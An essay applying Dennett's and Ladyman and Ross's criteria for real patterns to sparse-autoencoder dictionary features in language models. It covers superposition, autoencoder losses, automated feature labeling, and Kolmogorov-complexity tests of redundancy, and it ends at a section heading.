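# Ladyman and Ross's test for real patterns, applied to sparse-dictionary features in neural networks

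## Sparse dictionaries and Dennett's idea of a real pattern

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of another network, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and many of these directions match something people have a word for. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one such unit, A/1/3450, from a one-layer language model. It is active on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, but 81% of the tokens on which the unit is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. When the researchers set the unit to zero, the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse.

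Nobody examining the model one neuron at a time would have noticed this. A search for neurons with Arabic script among their twenty strongest examples found only one neuron, and only one of its examples contained Arabic script. The unit exists as a separate component only in the autoencoder, which raises the question of whether it is in the language model at all. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models in some sense consist of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", and they remained agnostic. However, they found a very similar unit in a second model that they had trained from a different random start (the two units' activations had a correlation of 0.91), and they took results like that as a sign that features have some existence beyond a single model.

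Philosophers have a similar dispute about beliefs. Daniel Dennett contributed to it in 1991 by tying the reality of a pattern to whether it shortens the description of some data, and in 2007 the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross built a general test of reality on that idea. Applying these ideas to neural networks requires distinguishing dictionary features from underlying features. A *dictionary feature* is one learned unit of a sparse autoencoder, consisting of a direction and a rule for when it is active. An *underlying feature* is a property that the network itself represents, if there is one, and a dictionary feature may or may not capture it.

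### Why researchers look past single neurons

When a language model processes a token, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. In the layer that Bricken and colleagues studied, the list has 512 entries, one per neuron, so each token becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space. Interpreting the list one entry at a time mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in that layer responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the image model Inception v1, a single neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

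The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A space with *n* dimensions can have only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. Features stored along almost perpendicular directions interfere slightly with each other. The total interference is small if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once.

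Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, set out a toy model of this. A list of features $\mathbf{x}$, most of them zero at any moment, passes through a narrower layer and out again:

$$\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the compressed version, $W$ is a matrix of learned weights, $\mathbf{b}$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\sum_{\mathbf{x}}\sum_i a_i(x_i - x_i')^2$, where $a_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. With five features and two hidden dimensions, the network represents more of the features as they become sparser.

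Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Bereska and Gavves list two rival explanations. The features may be orthogonal to one another but not aligned with the neurons, or noise during training may spread one feature over several neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample, a model with one on/off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive contexts, each with its own next token. If the neuron fires only in the first context, the model predicts that context's token with certainty and gives each of the other three tokens a probability of one third in the remaining contexts, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If the neuron fires in the first two contexts, the model always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition. Sparse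 autoencoders are designed on the assumption that something like superposition occurs, but they return a dictionary whether or not it does.

### The autoencoder and its loss

The autoencoder has two parts. An encoder turns the activations into feature strengths, and a decoder turns the strengths back into an approximation of the activations. In Bricken and colleagues' version:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

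Now $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of $n$ activations for one token, $\mathbf{f}$ is a list of $m$ feature strengths, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. $W_e$ (with $m$ rows and $n$ columns) and $W_d$ (with $n$ rows and $m$ columns) are learned weights, and $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$ are learned offsets. Column $i$ of $W_d$, which always has length one, is the direction of dictionary feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. The dictionary has more features than there are activations. In the dictionary that contains the Arabic unit, $m$ is 4,096 and $n$ is 512.

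With more directions than dimensions there are endlessly many ways to write the same $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum. The loss picks among them by rewarding sums with few terms. For a single token it is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-\hat{x}_j)^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i$$

Training minimises the average of this over all the recorded tokens, about 8 billion here. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the feature strengths, and the researcher chooses $\lambda$ to set how much sparsity counts against accuracy. No term in the formula depends on meaning or on what the language model does next. Bricken and colleagues therefore treat a feature's sensible effect on the model's output as independent evidence that the feature is more than a regularity in the training text, since the autoencoder was not trained on such effects.

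The L1 penalty has a known defect. Making every strength slightly smaller always lowers the penalty, so the trained autoencoder reports features as weaker than it should. The TopK variant avoids this by keeping the $k$ largest strengths and setting the rest to zero, which leaves only the reconstruction error in the loss:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-\hat{x}_j)^2$$

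The idea goes back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013). *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used it to avoid the shrinkage when training a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, and *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses it for the same reason. Even a dictionary that large leaves a lot out. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

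Training starts from random numbers, and researchers call that starting point the seed. The language model and the autoencoder each have one, and changing either can lead to a different dictionary. A feature that survives a change of seed may reflect the network, but a bias in the training method would survive it too. Besides readable features, Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of units that were active on roughly one token in ten million. Almost none of them made sense, and the researchers judged the cluster to be an artifact of autoencoder training. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose replication they published alongside the paper, found a similar cluster in another one-layer model. Nearly all its units shared one encoder direction, and the same direction came back with other seeds, which Nanda read as evidence of something true about the model. But when Nanda forced the autoencoder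 to avoid that direction, a new cluster formed along a different one, which suggests that the clusters come from the autoencoder's training.

### How features get their labels

The autoencoder produces numbered directions. Somebody added the label "Arabic script" to unit 3450 afterwards, by looking at the text on which it is active. Because there are thousands or millions of features, another language model now usually writes the labels. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces this practice to a 2023 project in which GPT-4 wrote explanations of single neurons. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude 2 49 examples per feature, including strong and weak activations, random text, and cases where the tokens that most strongly activate the feature appear in other contexts.

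A second step scores the label. In *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, one model writes a label from passages that activate the feature. A judge model then sees the label and 14 new passages in shuffled order, ten of them random, and predicts which ones activate the feature. The score is the judge's accuracy. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a cost of about $50 for labeling and scoring 540 features.

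A feature's label can score well and still be wrong. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier scoring method gave the explanation "the word stop" a high score because it gave too little weight to the other uses of "stop", where the feature is inactive. They expect such errors to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. Whether a feature is real is therefore a separate question from whether its label is accurate.

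### Dennett's criterion

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) is about whether beliefs are real. Some philosophers held that beliefs are real only if they correspond to definite structures in the brain, while others thought neuroscience would show that there are no beliefs. Dennett argued for a milder realism between these views, using simpler cases in which it is easier to judge whether a pattern is real.

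The best known of them is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, each cell counts how many of its eight neighbours are on. If the count is two, the cell stays as it is; if it is three, the cell is on at the next tick; otherwise it is off. That rule is the entire physics of the grid, but people who watch it run soon start to talk about other things, such as gliders. A glider is a group of five cells that changes shape for four ticks and then reappears one cell further along the diagonal. To find out where a lone glider will be after 400 ticks, one can apply the rule to the whole grid 400 times or move the shape 100 cells diagonally. The second method takes far less computation but carries a small risk of error, since stray debris may hit the glider on the way. Dennett adds that the grid can hold a general-purpose computer (a self-reproducing version would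 need about 10 trillion cells) and that the computer can play chess. An observer who knows this can predict the next state of trillions of cells by working out what a good move would be.

On the question of whether there are really gliders or only cells, Dennett holds that a pattern is real whenever the data have some description "more efficient than the bit map". The bit map records the data item by item, which here means the state of every cell. The pattern is real even if no one has found the shorter description.

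Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, thinks the Game of Life shows well how objects can persist as structure alone, since a glider soon consists of entirely different cells. He thinks it also misleads in two ways. The grid has a privileged bottom level, which the sciences may never reach, and a glider can be detected only in the grid itself, whereas scientists usually accept an object after several independent kinds of measurement agree on it. A neural network is closer to the Game of Life than most things scientists study, since a researcher can record every activation exactly. But unlike a glider, a feature can show up in more than one way, both in the text that activates it and in what the network does when someone switches it off.

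### Measuring a shorter description

Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, explain compression with two strings of a million digits. One records tosses of a fair coin, and the other repeats "01". A short program can produce the second by printing "01" half a million times, but the first has no description substantially shorter than the digits themselves. The founders of algorithmic information theory proposed that a string is random exactly when it is incompressible in this sense, and Dennett added that a string has a pattern to the extent that it is not random.

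The Kolmogorov complexity of the data $D$, written $K(D)$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs $D$. It is small for the repeating string and about a million bits for the coin tosses. The conditional form, $K(D|P)$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs $D$ given $P$ as input. Suñé and Martínez give the example of a recorded conversation. A program with access to a library of speech statistics can usually be shorter than one without it, and the saving, $K(D) - K(D|P)$, measures how much information the library $P$ carries about the recording $D$. The choice of programming language changes these lengths only by a constant that does not depend on the data. In practice, researchers use approximations because no general procedure computes $K$. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) names the usual one, the minimum description length principle, which selects the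 model that gives the shortest combined description of the model and the data.

A sparse autoencoder might fit this scheme. The bit map is the record of all activations, 512 numbers for every token. The alternative is to send the dictionary once, about 2 million numbers for the Arabic unit's decoder, and then for each token only the few active features and their strengths. Over 8 billion tokens, the dictionary adds a negligible amount to the length of the description. But the reconstruction is inexact, so a description that recovers the original record must also list the errors, which may cancel the saving in length.

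Bricken and colleagues tried something close to this. They looked for a measure by which the best dictionary would minimise the total information of the autoencoder and the data together, but found that this total did not generally track how interpretable or sparse the features were. Some dictionaries with hundreds of features active per token had a lower total than sparser ones because their errors were smaller. This result weakens the hope that compression will identify the features people find meaningful. Perhaps the measure was poor. Or perhaps the shortest description of a network's activations is not the most readable one, in which case readability is weak evidence of reality in Dennett's sense.

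A dictionary can also be sparse and reconstruct activations perfectly without containing any structure. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary could do this with one active feature per token, by having a separate direction for every possible activation. Dennett had dealt with the same trick in a footnote. A picture of 900 black or white dots seems to need only a very short message if sender and receiver have agreed to call it "F", but a system with a name for every possible picture needs names 900 bits long. A measure of compression therefore has to take the code into account as well as the message.

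### Several patterns in the same data

Dennett's criterion leaves open two questions that matter for dictionary features, and the first is what exactly the pattern is. Suñé and Martínez point out that if $D$ is compressible, then there are patterns in $D$, but this doesn't tell us whether a particular $P$ is one of them. A dictionary as a whole could compress a network's activations even if many of its 4,096 units contributed nothing.

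Dennett was also deliberately generous about how many patterns there can be. Suppose a series of dots follows a simple rule with many exceptions. Jones bets on the next dot using the simple rule and budgets for frequent losses. Brown has found some order in the exceptions and bets using a far more complicated rule that fails only 5% of the time. Brown may call Jones's pattern a mere appearance, but Jones can reply that it makes money, perhaps more than Brown's, because the simple rule leaves time for more bets. For Dennett both patterns are real, and the choice between them depends on how much errors matter and how much calculation is practical. He went further with beliefs, arguing that two interpretations of the same person could predict different actions and each do well over the long run, with no deeper fact to settle which was right. Dennett declined to say whether this amounts to realism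 or to treating beliefs as useful instruments.

Science has many cases of this kind. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, gives the example of the height of the sea surface. An ellipsoid about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles fits the measurements roughly. A more complicated surface with broad hills and valleys, some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, fits them better, and adding local differences of centimetres improves the fit further. Oceanographers assign a different cause to each pattern and keep all three. Dictionaries can also describe the same data at different levels of detail. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features on the same layer, and the larger ones split features that the smaller ones combine, down to separate features for "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics. Bricken and colleagues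 allow that there may be no correct number of features. On Dennett's view, that need not count against any of the dictionaries.

According to McAllister, Ladyman and Ross wanted to keep the number of real patterns from exploding, and to keep a pattern's reality from depending on how much noise an observer will tolerate. McAllister doubts that any criterion can do both, and concludes that all patterns in data are equally real. Ladyman and Ross's test is stricter than Dennett's. A real pattern must be projectible, meaning that it supports correct inferences about cases that weren't used to find it, and a more compressed description must not make it redundant. Do the features that sparse autoencoders find, including the Arabic unit and the millions of others like it, pass this test? And does a feature fail just because it turns up in only one model, one training run or one dataset?

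## Ladyman and Ross's two conditions, and how to apply them to a dictionary feature

Ladyman and Ross set out their test in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), as part of a view they call rainforest realism. Ross had already used the name for a chapter on Dennett's ideas, *Rainforest Realism* (2000). The name contrasts with the "desert landscape" of the philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that the things that exist are those the best overall scientific theory has to refer to. Quine imagined this theory in a strict logical language that mentions only physical objects and sets of them, so species and markets would not count as things in their own right.

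Ladyman thinks Quine's list leaves out far too much. Most of physics deals with things that aren't fundamental, so the list excludes those too, and it is blank for now because the most fundamental theories are still incomplete. Adding the other sciences doesn't work either, because their objects don't belong to a single domain. For example, continuum mechanics treats an iron bar as continuous matter, while an atomic model treats it as a lattice of particles, and a single theory can't combine the two.

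Rainforest realism keeps both descriptions because each picks out real patterns at its own scale. Ladyman and Ross call this a scale-relative ontology, meaning that what exists depends on the scale and domain of description and that no level is privileged. For example, the best vacuum made on Earth is denser than the gases astrophysicists study, so whether a region of space contains a gas depends on the scale. It doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, just as classical mechanics is useless for electrons no matter who uses it. For a language model, the view implies that neurons are no more real by default than directions across many neurons, that fine-grained features are no more real by default than coarse ones, and that each has to pass the test.

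"Real" has a fairly modest sense here. Ladyman and Ross are realists about what the sciences describe, but they treat talk of self-standing individual objects, including chairs and electrons, as a useful tool. Some readers found this confusing. In *Protecting rainforest realism* (Stanford, Humphreys and colleagues, 2010), a symposium on the book, Katherine Hawley notes that individual things sometimes appear in it as real patterns and sometimes as bookkeeping devices for tracking real patterns. The bookkeeping reading suits dictionary features well. The name A/1/3450 is an address in one dictionary, and a second dictionary may have the same pattern at another address or spread over several. The test can establish whether there is a pattern at the address, but rainforest realists would not ask whether the unit is a thing in its own right.

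### The definition, clause by clause

Aames (2021), in *Real Pattern Emergence*, uses two of Dennett's examples to explain why Ladyman and Ross wanted more than his criterion. One can predict a thermostat by supposing that it prefers the room to be at 68 degrees, believes the room is at 64 and therefore decides to turn on the furnace, but one can predict it just as well without mentioning beliefs. A chess computer's next move is far harder to predict that way, and perhaps impossible, so beliefs are indispensable for predicting the computer but not the thermostat. Dennett later seemed to make indispensability depend on how much error an observer will tolerate. Ladyman and Ross object that the condition then excludes nothing, since presumably any way of compressing data is indispensable at some level of tolerance.

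Ladyman and Ross define a real pattern by two conditions on page 233 of the book. First, the pattern must be projectible. Second, it must have a model that carries information about some pattern D in an encoding with less logical depth than the bit map of D. The second condition also requires that no physically possible device could project D from another real pattern of lower logical depth.

As Suñé and Martínez explain projection, x projects y if one can calculate y from x. For example, the present positions and velocities of some bodies in space project the position and velocity of one of them next year if some computation leads from the former to the latter. In terms of program length, K(y|x) is zero, apart from a small constant. A pattern such as a law of gravity is projectible if it makes such calculations possible for many unobserved values of x.

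The requirement to cover many cases is meant to rule out a machine with the single rule "given x, output y". Suñé and Martínez doubt that it does, because one can combine all the inputs into one large x and all the outputs into one large y, and the same rule still works. They prefer to require that the program doing the calculation be very short. This makes sense for dictionary features, since a table listing a million tokens and the feature's strength on each would reproduce those strengths perfectly but be useless for any token not in the table.

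Aames gives an example of a pattern that is present but not projectible. Suppose the first ten throws of a fair die all come up six, which happens about once in 60 million tries. The instruction "print ten sixes" compresses the record, but anyone who keeps betting on six will soon lose. Aames requires only that a pattern support better-than-chance predictions, a much weaker requirement than fixing y completely. Dictionary features can hardly meet a stronger standard than this. Someone who predicts Arabic script whenever unit A/1/3450 is active will be wrong 19% of the time, but will still do about 600 times better than someone who picks tokens at random.

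The definition mentions a model because scientists often can't observe a pattern directly, as with the interior of the Sun. It uses logical depth, the number of computing steps needed to produce data from their shortest program, as a measure of efficiency. This is unusual, since most of the literature uses Kolmogorov complexity, which doesn't count how long the program runs. In the Game of Life, a short program containing little more than the starting grid and the rule can produce a record of the grid over a million ticks. Knowing about gliders hardly shortens that program, but it saves computing steps, which a measure based on program length cannot capture.

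The phrase "physically possible device" makes redundancy depend on what any computer could do, not on what people can calculate. Ladyman and Ross decide which computations are possible using Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy a computation requires. Aames replies that nobody knows how much energy the universe contains (the total may be zero), and that using the solar system's energy instead would be as arbitrary as using human abilities. McAllister objects to the phrase on other grounds. Ladyman and Ross also require that physics allow someone to occupy the perspective from which a pattern is projectible. Ladyman later explained that nobody can use a theory of the whole universe, because its users can't include a complete description of themselves and need some channel through which information reaches them. These issues cause little trouble for neural networks, because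 researchers can record every activation and run the calculations on existing computers.

### A redundant string that passes

The last part of the definition is the one meant to exclude redundant patterns, and it doesn't work. To show this, Suñé and Martínez restate the definition in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. A string P is real if there is a dataset D that meets two conditions:

$$K(D)-K(D|P)>0$$

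$$\text{no string } R \text{ has both } K(D|R)=0 \text{ and } K(R)<K(P)$$

The first condition requires P to carry some information about D. The second excludes P if some simpler string R is enough to produce all of D.

Suñé and Martínez then build a dataset, D, from three random binary strings, A1, A2 and A3, of 200 megabytes (MB) each. They join the strings into a 600 MB string, A, and D is two copies of A, or 1,200 MB. Because A is random, no program much shorter than 600 MB can produce D. They also make a 400 MB string, Q, by adding 200 MB of fresh random noise to A1.

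A is a pattern in D. Given A, a program of about 54 bytes can print it twice. A1 is a pattern too. A researcher who discovered only that A1 occurs twice would have learned something valuable about D, as a geneticist might by finding one repeated stretch of a genome. Given A1, a program for D still has to contain A2 and A3, so it is about 400 MB long. Given Q, a program can remove the noise to get A1 and then continue in the same way, so it is also about 400 MB long.

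| String | Its own length | Program still needed for D | Information about D | 2007 definition | Repaired definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 MB | about 54 bytes | about 600 MB | passes | passes |
| A1 | 200 MB | about 400 MB | about 200 MB | passes | passes |
| Q | 400 MB | about 400 MB | about 200 MB | passes | fails |

Q passes the 2007 definition although half of it is noise and the other half is A1. The reason is that the definition has different standards for a pattern and its rival. A pattern needs to carry only some information about D, but a rival can displace it only by supplying everything. A1 can't supply all of D, so it can't displace Q, and neither can any other string shorter than 600 MB. In general, one can take any real pattern and attach noise to it, and the result passes as long as it stays shorter than K(D). (McAllister reads the same clause as admitting at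 most one pattern per dataset, which would be the opposite fault.)

It would be worse to require only that a rival carry some information about D, because any simpler string with a little information would then displace a more informative one. Keeping the shorter of any two strings doesn't help either. The first half of A2 is shorter than A1, but it describes a different part of D, and a full description needs both. A redundancy condition therefore has to compare which information two strings carry, as well as how much.

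The repair that Suñé and Martínez propose does this with conditional complexity. A string Q that carries information about D is *D-dispensable* if there is another string P such that:

$$K(D|P,Q)=K(D|P) \qquad\text{and}\qquad K(P)<K(Q)$$

The equation means that someone who already has P gains nothing from Q. The inequality ensures that when each string makes the other superfluous, the simpler one stays. A pattern is real if it carries information about at least one dataset for which it isn't dispensable. In the example, let P be A1. A program for D is about 400 MB long given A1, with or without Q, so the equation holds. A1 is also simpler than Q, at 200 MB against 400 MB, so Q is dispensable and A1 stays. A stays too, because no simpler string contains everything it contributes. The repaired test therefore allows a whole and one of its parts to both be real, which matters for dictionaries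 that describe the same activations at different levels of detail.

### What the repair leaves open

Suñé and Martínez admit that it is probably possible to make any string real by constructing a dataset for it. For example, if D is a random string P written twice, then P compresses D and is indispensable to it. They conclude that such definitions are interesting only if the data come from the world, through actual research, and they leave it to others to say exactly which data qualify. Similarly, when testing the features of a sparse autoencoder, the data have to be the network's own activations rather than the autoencoder's reconstructions of them. The reconstructions are sums of dictionary directions by construction, so the dictionary would describe them perfectly.

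Another difficulty arises even when the data contain no repetition. Let D be 600 MB of random digits, and let P be the first 200 MB of them. Given P, a program for D needs only the other 400 MB, so P carries information about D, and no simpler string carries the same information. On a literal reading of the formulas, P is a real pattern in D, even though D has no pattern. Suñé and Martínez could answer that they reserve the word "pattern" for whatever makes data compressible. P doesn't make D compressible, since P and the rest of D together take up 600 MB, as much as the bit map.

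A dictionary could contain something like P if one unit's direction copied the activations of a single training token. We can exclude such a unit by requiring a feature to save more bits than it takes to describe, and also by requiring it to work on new cases. The repaired definition doesn't mention new cases because it replaces projectibility with information about D, so even the ten sixes might count as a pattern in the first ten throws. Anyone who adopts the repair therefore has to restore Ladyman and Ross's first clause.

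### Approximation, counterfactuals and triangulation

Under Ladyman and Ross's principle of non-redundancy, a pattern is real only if a full reconstruction of the data requires it. Ladyman has since stressed that the patterns scientists use are lossy, meaning that we can recover the underlying system from them only approximately or probabilistically. For example, the ideal gas laws describe a gas with three quantities, although its particles have something like 10²³ degrees of freedom. Boyle's law, by which pressure is inversely proportional to volume at a fixed temperature, holds only roughly and only if the volume changes slowly.

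This is hard to reconcile with the demand for a full reconstruction. One option is to attach a list of errors to the lossy description and count the list's length too. Another is to fix an acceptable level of error in advance, but that brings back the observer's tolerance for noise, which Ladyman and Ross wanted to eliminate. The same choice arises for sparse autoencoders. A complete list of errors gives equal weight to errors that change the model's next prediction and errors that change nothing. A tolerance based on the model's predictions would avoid this and seems less arbitrary than a percentage of squared error, but somebody still has to choose it.

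Ladyman also holds that a real pattern supports counterfactual inferences, which are about what would happen if things were different. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, implies that the Earth's orbit would be less stable without the Moon. A mere regularity in the observations doesn't support such inferences. In a neural network, researchers can test counterfactuals directly by changing an internal activation and observing what the network then does. Suppose a unit is active on Arabic script but the network makes no use of that unit's direction. The feature would then be a pattern in the activations but not in the network's behaviour. Researchers could use it to predict the unit's activity on new text, but they would be wrong to predict that switching the unit off would change the network's output.

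Kyle Stanford objects that this commitment to counterfactuals explains nothing, because crediting a theory with describing such a structure in the world only restates that its predictions succeed. Ladyman and Ross reply that the commitment changes what scientists do. Scientists who think an old law captured more than a run of observations have a reason to recover it from the new theory. Einstein, for example, recovered the classical equation for gravity as a limit of general relativity. By the same reasoning, a researcher who takes a feature to be real should expect to find some trace of it in a better dictionary and should want an explanation if there is none. This seems a fair reply about practice, but it doesn't quite answer Stanford's objection about explanation.

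Counterfactual support doesn't have to hold everywhere. A real pendulum behaves like the textbook model only approximately and for a limited time, and the laws of ray optics hold only when the wavelength of light is small compared with the objects it meets. The wave theory of light explains why ray optics fails outside that range. So a feature that stops working on some kind of text, or that has no counterpart in another model, may still be real in the domain where it works. The case for it is stronger if someone can explain why it fails elsewhere.

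Finally, Ladyman ties belief in an object to *triangulation*, the detection of the same thing through several independent methods or in several domains. Triangulation has an epistemic side, since a theory is better supported when independent lines of evidence agree, and an ontological side, since a real object shows up in more than one way. The last doubters accepted atoms only after several precise measurements of Avogadro's number, made by entirely different processes, agreed. Geologists proposed tectonic plates to explain geological and fossil evidence, but they generally accepted the theory only once they had data about magnetic field lines on the ocean floor. Physicists concluded that cosmic rays are charged particles, not photons, when they found that the Earth's magnetic field affects the rays' intensity.

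These examples are persuasive because the methods were so different. Agreement between two sparse autoencoders that differ only in their seeds is more like repeating a measurement with the same kind of instrument. Agreement between the text that activates a unit and the effect of switching it off is better evidence, because that effect plays no part in the autoencoder's training. The 2007 definition doesn't require triangulation, though, since a pattern needs to carry information about at least one other pattern, not several. A feature that turns up only once lacks an important kind of support, but the definition doesn't exclude it for that reason.

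### The pattern, the data and the rival

Ladyman and Ross wrote about the sciences in general, and Suñé and Martínez wrote about strings of digits. Applying Ladyman and Ross's test to a dictionary feature requires several decisions that neither pair made, and someone else could reasonably decide differently.

The best candidate for the pattern is the feature's direction together with its activation rule, which is also how this report defines a dictionary feature. The direction alone is a list of 512 numbers and predicts nothing without a rule for when the feature is active. The firing record, which lists the feature's strength on every token, is closer to what Suñé and Martínez call a string, but it covers only tokens that researchers have already processed. The label, such as "active on Arabic script", applies to new text, but it can be wrong even when the feature is good. Given the activations,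 the direction and rule generate the firing record for any text, and they are also compact. In Bricken and colleagues' autoencoder, a unit's rule needs 512 weights and an offset (plus one offset vector that all the units share), or about 16,000 bits at 32 bits per number. An uncompressed record of whether the unit is on or off over 8 billion tokens takes 8 billion bits. In a TopK autoencoder the full rule is longer, because whether a feature is active also depends on the strength of all the other features.

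The choice of data determines what the feature is a pattern in. If the data are activations, a feature that passes the test is a pattern in the network's internal states. If the data are text, it is a pattern in the language, and Arabic script would be such a pattern even if no network had ever been trained. If the data are the probabilities the network gives to possible next tokens, with or without an intervention, it is a pattern in the network's behaviour. A feature can pass on some of these kinds of data and fail on others, so "this feature is real" is incomplete without specifying the kind of data. Within each kind, the data should also be a fair sample. A set of passages that a researcher collected because they activate the unit is uncomfortably close to the dataset made of two copies of P.

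A feature that arose by accident in training can still be a real pattern. Suñé and Martínez discuss a pattern in the DNA of the worm *C. elegans*, in which clusters of the bases A and T recur roughly every ten bases. The length of that interval may well be an accident, but the clusters matter to geneticists because they appear to allow inserted genes to work in regions that would otherwise silence them. Similarly, a feature could owe its existence to one language model's random starting weights and still do necessary work in that model. An accident in the autoencoder's training is more worrying, because the feature may then reflect the autoencoder rather than the language model.

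Possible rivals include single neurons, other features from the same dictionary, features from another dictionary, and simple properties of the text. For example, a very short program can check whether a character is Arabic. If that program predicted everything about the data that the Arabic unit predicts, it could replace the unit. Nothing may be lost, since the program could be the better description of the same pattern.

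The network itself is the dictionary's strongest competitor as a short description of the activations. Specifying a token from a vocabulary of 65,536 takes 16 bits, whereas 512 activations at 32 bits each take 16,384 bits. Because the network computes the activations from the tokens, the shortest description of the activations over billions of tokens is very probably the text plus the network's weights. A dictionary with its list of errors is unlikely to be nearly as short, so every feature would be redundant if total length were all that counted.

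The same objection applies to gliders, since the rule and the starting grid reproduce everything they do. There are two replies. First, under Suñé and Martínez's repair, a rival has to be simpler than the pattern it displaces, and a network takes far more numbers to describe than a single feature. Second, Ladyman and Ross count computing steps, and a feature can save a lot of them. Someone who knows what the Arabic unit does can predict, without running the model, that switching it off will worsen the model's predictions of Arabic characters. A fair rival therefore has to be about as easy to use as the feature. Someone who believes only in the lowest level of description will reject this restriction, but a rainforest realist has no reason to accept that desert landscape.

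### From Kolmogorov complexity to a code length

Nobody can carry out the repaired test exactly, because no program computes K for every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program did. With a few extra lines, it could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. The extended program might be 11,000 bits long, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the original program can't exist.

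Upper limits are easy to find, since any program that outputs D shows that K(D) is at most as long as that program. But the repair depends on whether K(D|P,Q) equals K(D|P), and the difference between two upper limits may be nothing like the difference between the true values. In practice one has to replace K with a code length L, the number of bits that a particular, fully specified coding scheme uses. Let R be the rest of the description, such as the other features in the dictionary. A feature *f* earns its place if:

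$$L(D|R)-L(D|R,f) > L(f)$$

The left side is the number of bits that *f* saves, and the right side is the number needed to describe *f*.

Suñé and Martínez's strings show why R matters. They point out that a researcher who hasn't noticed that A2 and A3 also repeat has to write each of them twice, which takes 800 MB. With A1 as the only pattern, the total is 200 + 800 = 1,000 MB, 200 MB less than the bit map. With Q instead, it is 400 + 800 = 1,200 MB, which saves nothing. But if Q had only 100 MB of noise, the total would be 1,100 MB, and Q would seem worth including. Only a comparison with A1 would show that it isn't, because once A1 is in the description, Q saves nothing and adds 300 MB. The order also matters. If Q were included first, A1 would save nothing, so the researcher has to apply Suñé and Martínez's rule that the simpler string stays. Near-duplicate features in a dictionary create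 the same problem, because each looks useless while the other is present, but removing both would lose something.

This comparison must be made for each feature separately, and a score for the whole dictionary can't replace it. Suñé and Martínez make a related point about two-part codes, a standard method for separating pattern from noise. For a noisy picture of a cross, one part of the code captures the cross and the other captures the noise. The method extracts all the regularities at once, whereas scientists usually look for partial ones. For example, geneticists study stretches of DNA rich in one particular pair of bases, although knowing where these stretches are isn't enough to reconstruct a genome. Likewise, a good feature may belong to a dictionary that compresses the activations poorly.

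For activations, the coding scheme has to specify how finely to round the numbers and how to encode the strengths and the errors. For text, we can more naturally use the model's own predictions, encoding each token in about −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. If switching a feature off lowers that probability from one half to one quarter, the token takes two bits to encode instead of one. The loss in prediction is therefore a code length, but it measures how useful the feature is to the model, not how accurate the reconstruction is.

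The choice of programming language affects K only by a constant, but whether a feature counts as redundant can depend on which coding scheme replaces K, so a result that holds under only one scheme is weak. A researcher can show that a description isn't the shortest by producing a shorter one, but can't in general show that no shorter one exists. A claim that a feature is non-redundant therefore always means that people have tried descriptions without it and found none shorter.

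For a dictionary feature, then, the test comes down to the following questions:

1. Which direction and activation rule is the candidate, and in which activations, text or behaviour is it supposed to be a pattern? The data must not come from the dictionary's own output or from examples chosen because they activate the feature.
2. With the direction and rule fixed, does the feature support better-than-chance predictions about data that played no part in finding it?
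3. Does it support correct predictions about what the network does when someone changes the feature's strength? A feature that fails here may still be a pattern in the activations.
4. Does it save more bits than it takes to describe, under a stated code?
5. Is there a simpler description, about as easy to use, that leaves the feature with nothing to add?
6. Do methods with different biases find the same feature? Agreement makes it more likely that the pattern belongs to the network, but a feature that only one method finds can still meet both of Ladyman and Ross's conditions.

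## Four views on whether dictionary features are real

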